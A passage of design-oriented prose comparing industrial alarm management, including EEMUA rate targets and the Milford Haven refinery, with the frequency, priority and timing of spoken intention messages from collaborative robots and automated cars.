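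The target of one alarm every ten minutes therefore doesn't carry over. The cobot that sounds a tone every 40 seconds gives 90 signals an hour, 15 times the EEMUA target. Suppose, using invented figures, that each tone takes 1.5 seconds of the worker's attention and each alarm takes two minutes. The 90 tones would then take 135 seconds, or about 4% of the hour, while six alarms would take 20%. By this measure the cobot is less demanding, although 90 small interruptions may still irritate the worker more than six large ones.

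Missing an alarm also usually matters more than missing an intention message. The fault behind a missed alarm usually continues and may get worse, whereas if a worker misses a tone before a routine move, the arm normally finishes the move without incident. The exception is a wrong or dangerous move, which the worker could have stopped. Each intention message is therefore harder to justify, because its value depends on rare cases that the machine may not detect.

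Before alarm engineers add an alarm, they write down its cause, what will happen if the operator ignores it, what the operator should do, and how long that takes. Designers of intention messages could use a similar method by asking what a person might do differently after hearing each message. A worker who hears "Arm swinging left" may pull in an elbow, but "Optimising grip" probably won't change what the worker does, so it should be shown on a screen rather than spoken.

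Some messages are useful even though they require no action, and a rule taken straight from alarm management would wrongly remove them. In *When2Talk*, for example, such messages reassured passengers who doubted the car. Milford Haven is better read as a reason never to give them the same sound or priority level as messages that do require action. If nearly everything carries the same urgency, as 87% of the refinery's alarms did, people have no way to pick out the exception.

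Alarm floods have an equivalent in cars, but on a shorter timescale. Alarms come in bursts because one fault sets off many sensors, and a car's announcements do the same when a busy junction contains a cyclist, a red light, a pedestrian and a change of lane. An average of one message a minute could hide five in 20 seconds. If each takes four seconds to hear and recover from, the messages take up all of the driver's time just when the road needs most attention. Counting messages over ten minutes, which suits a refinery, would miss such a burst.

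When a burst of messages comes, a car or cobot can drop any message about an action it has already taken. Reading out "Slowing for the cyclist" after the cyclist has gone would only delay the next message. A refinery alarm usually stays on the operator's list until someone deals with it, because the fault is still there.
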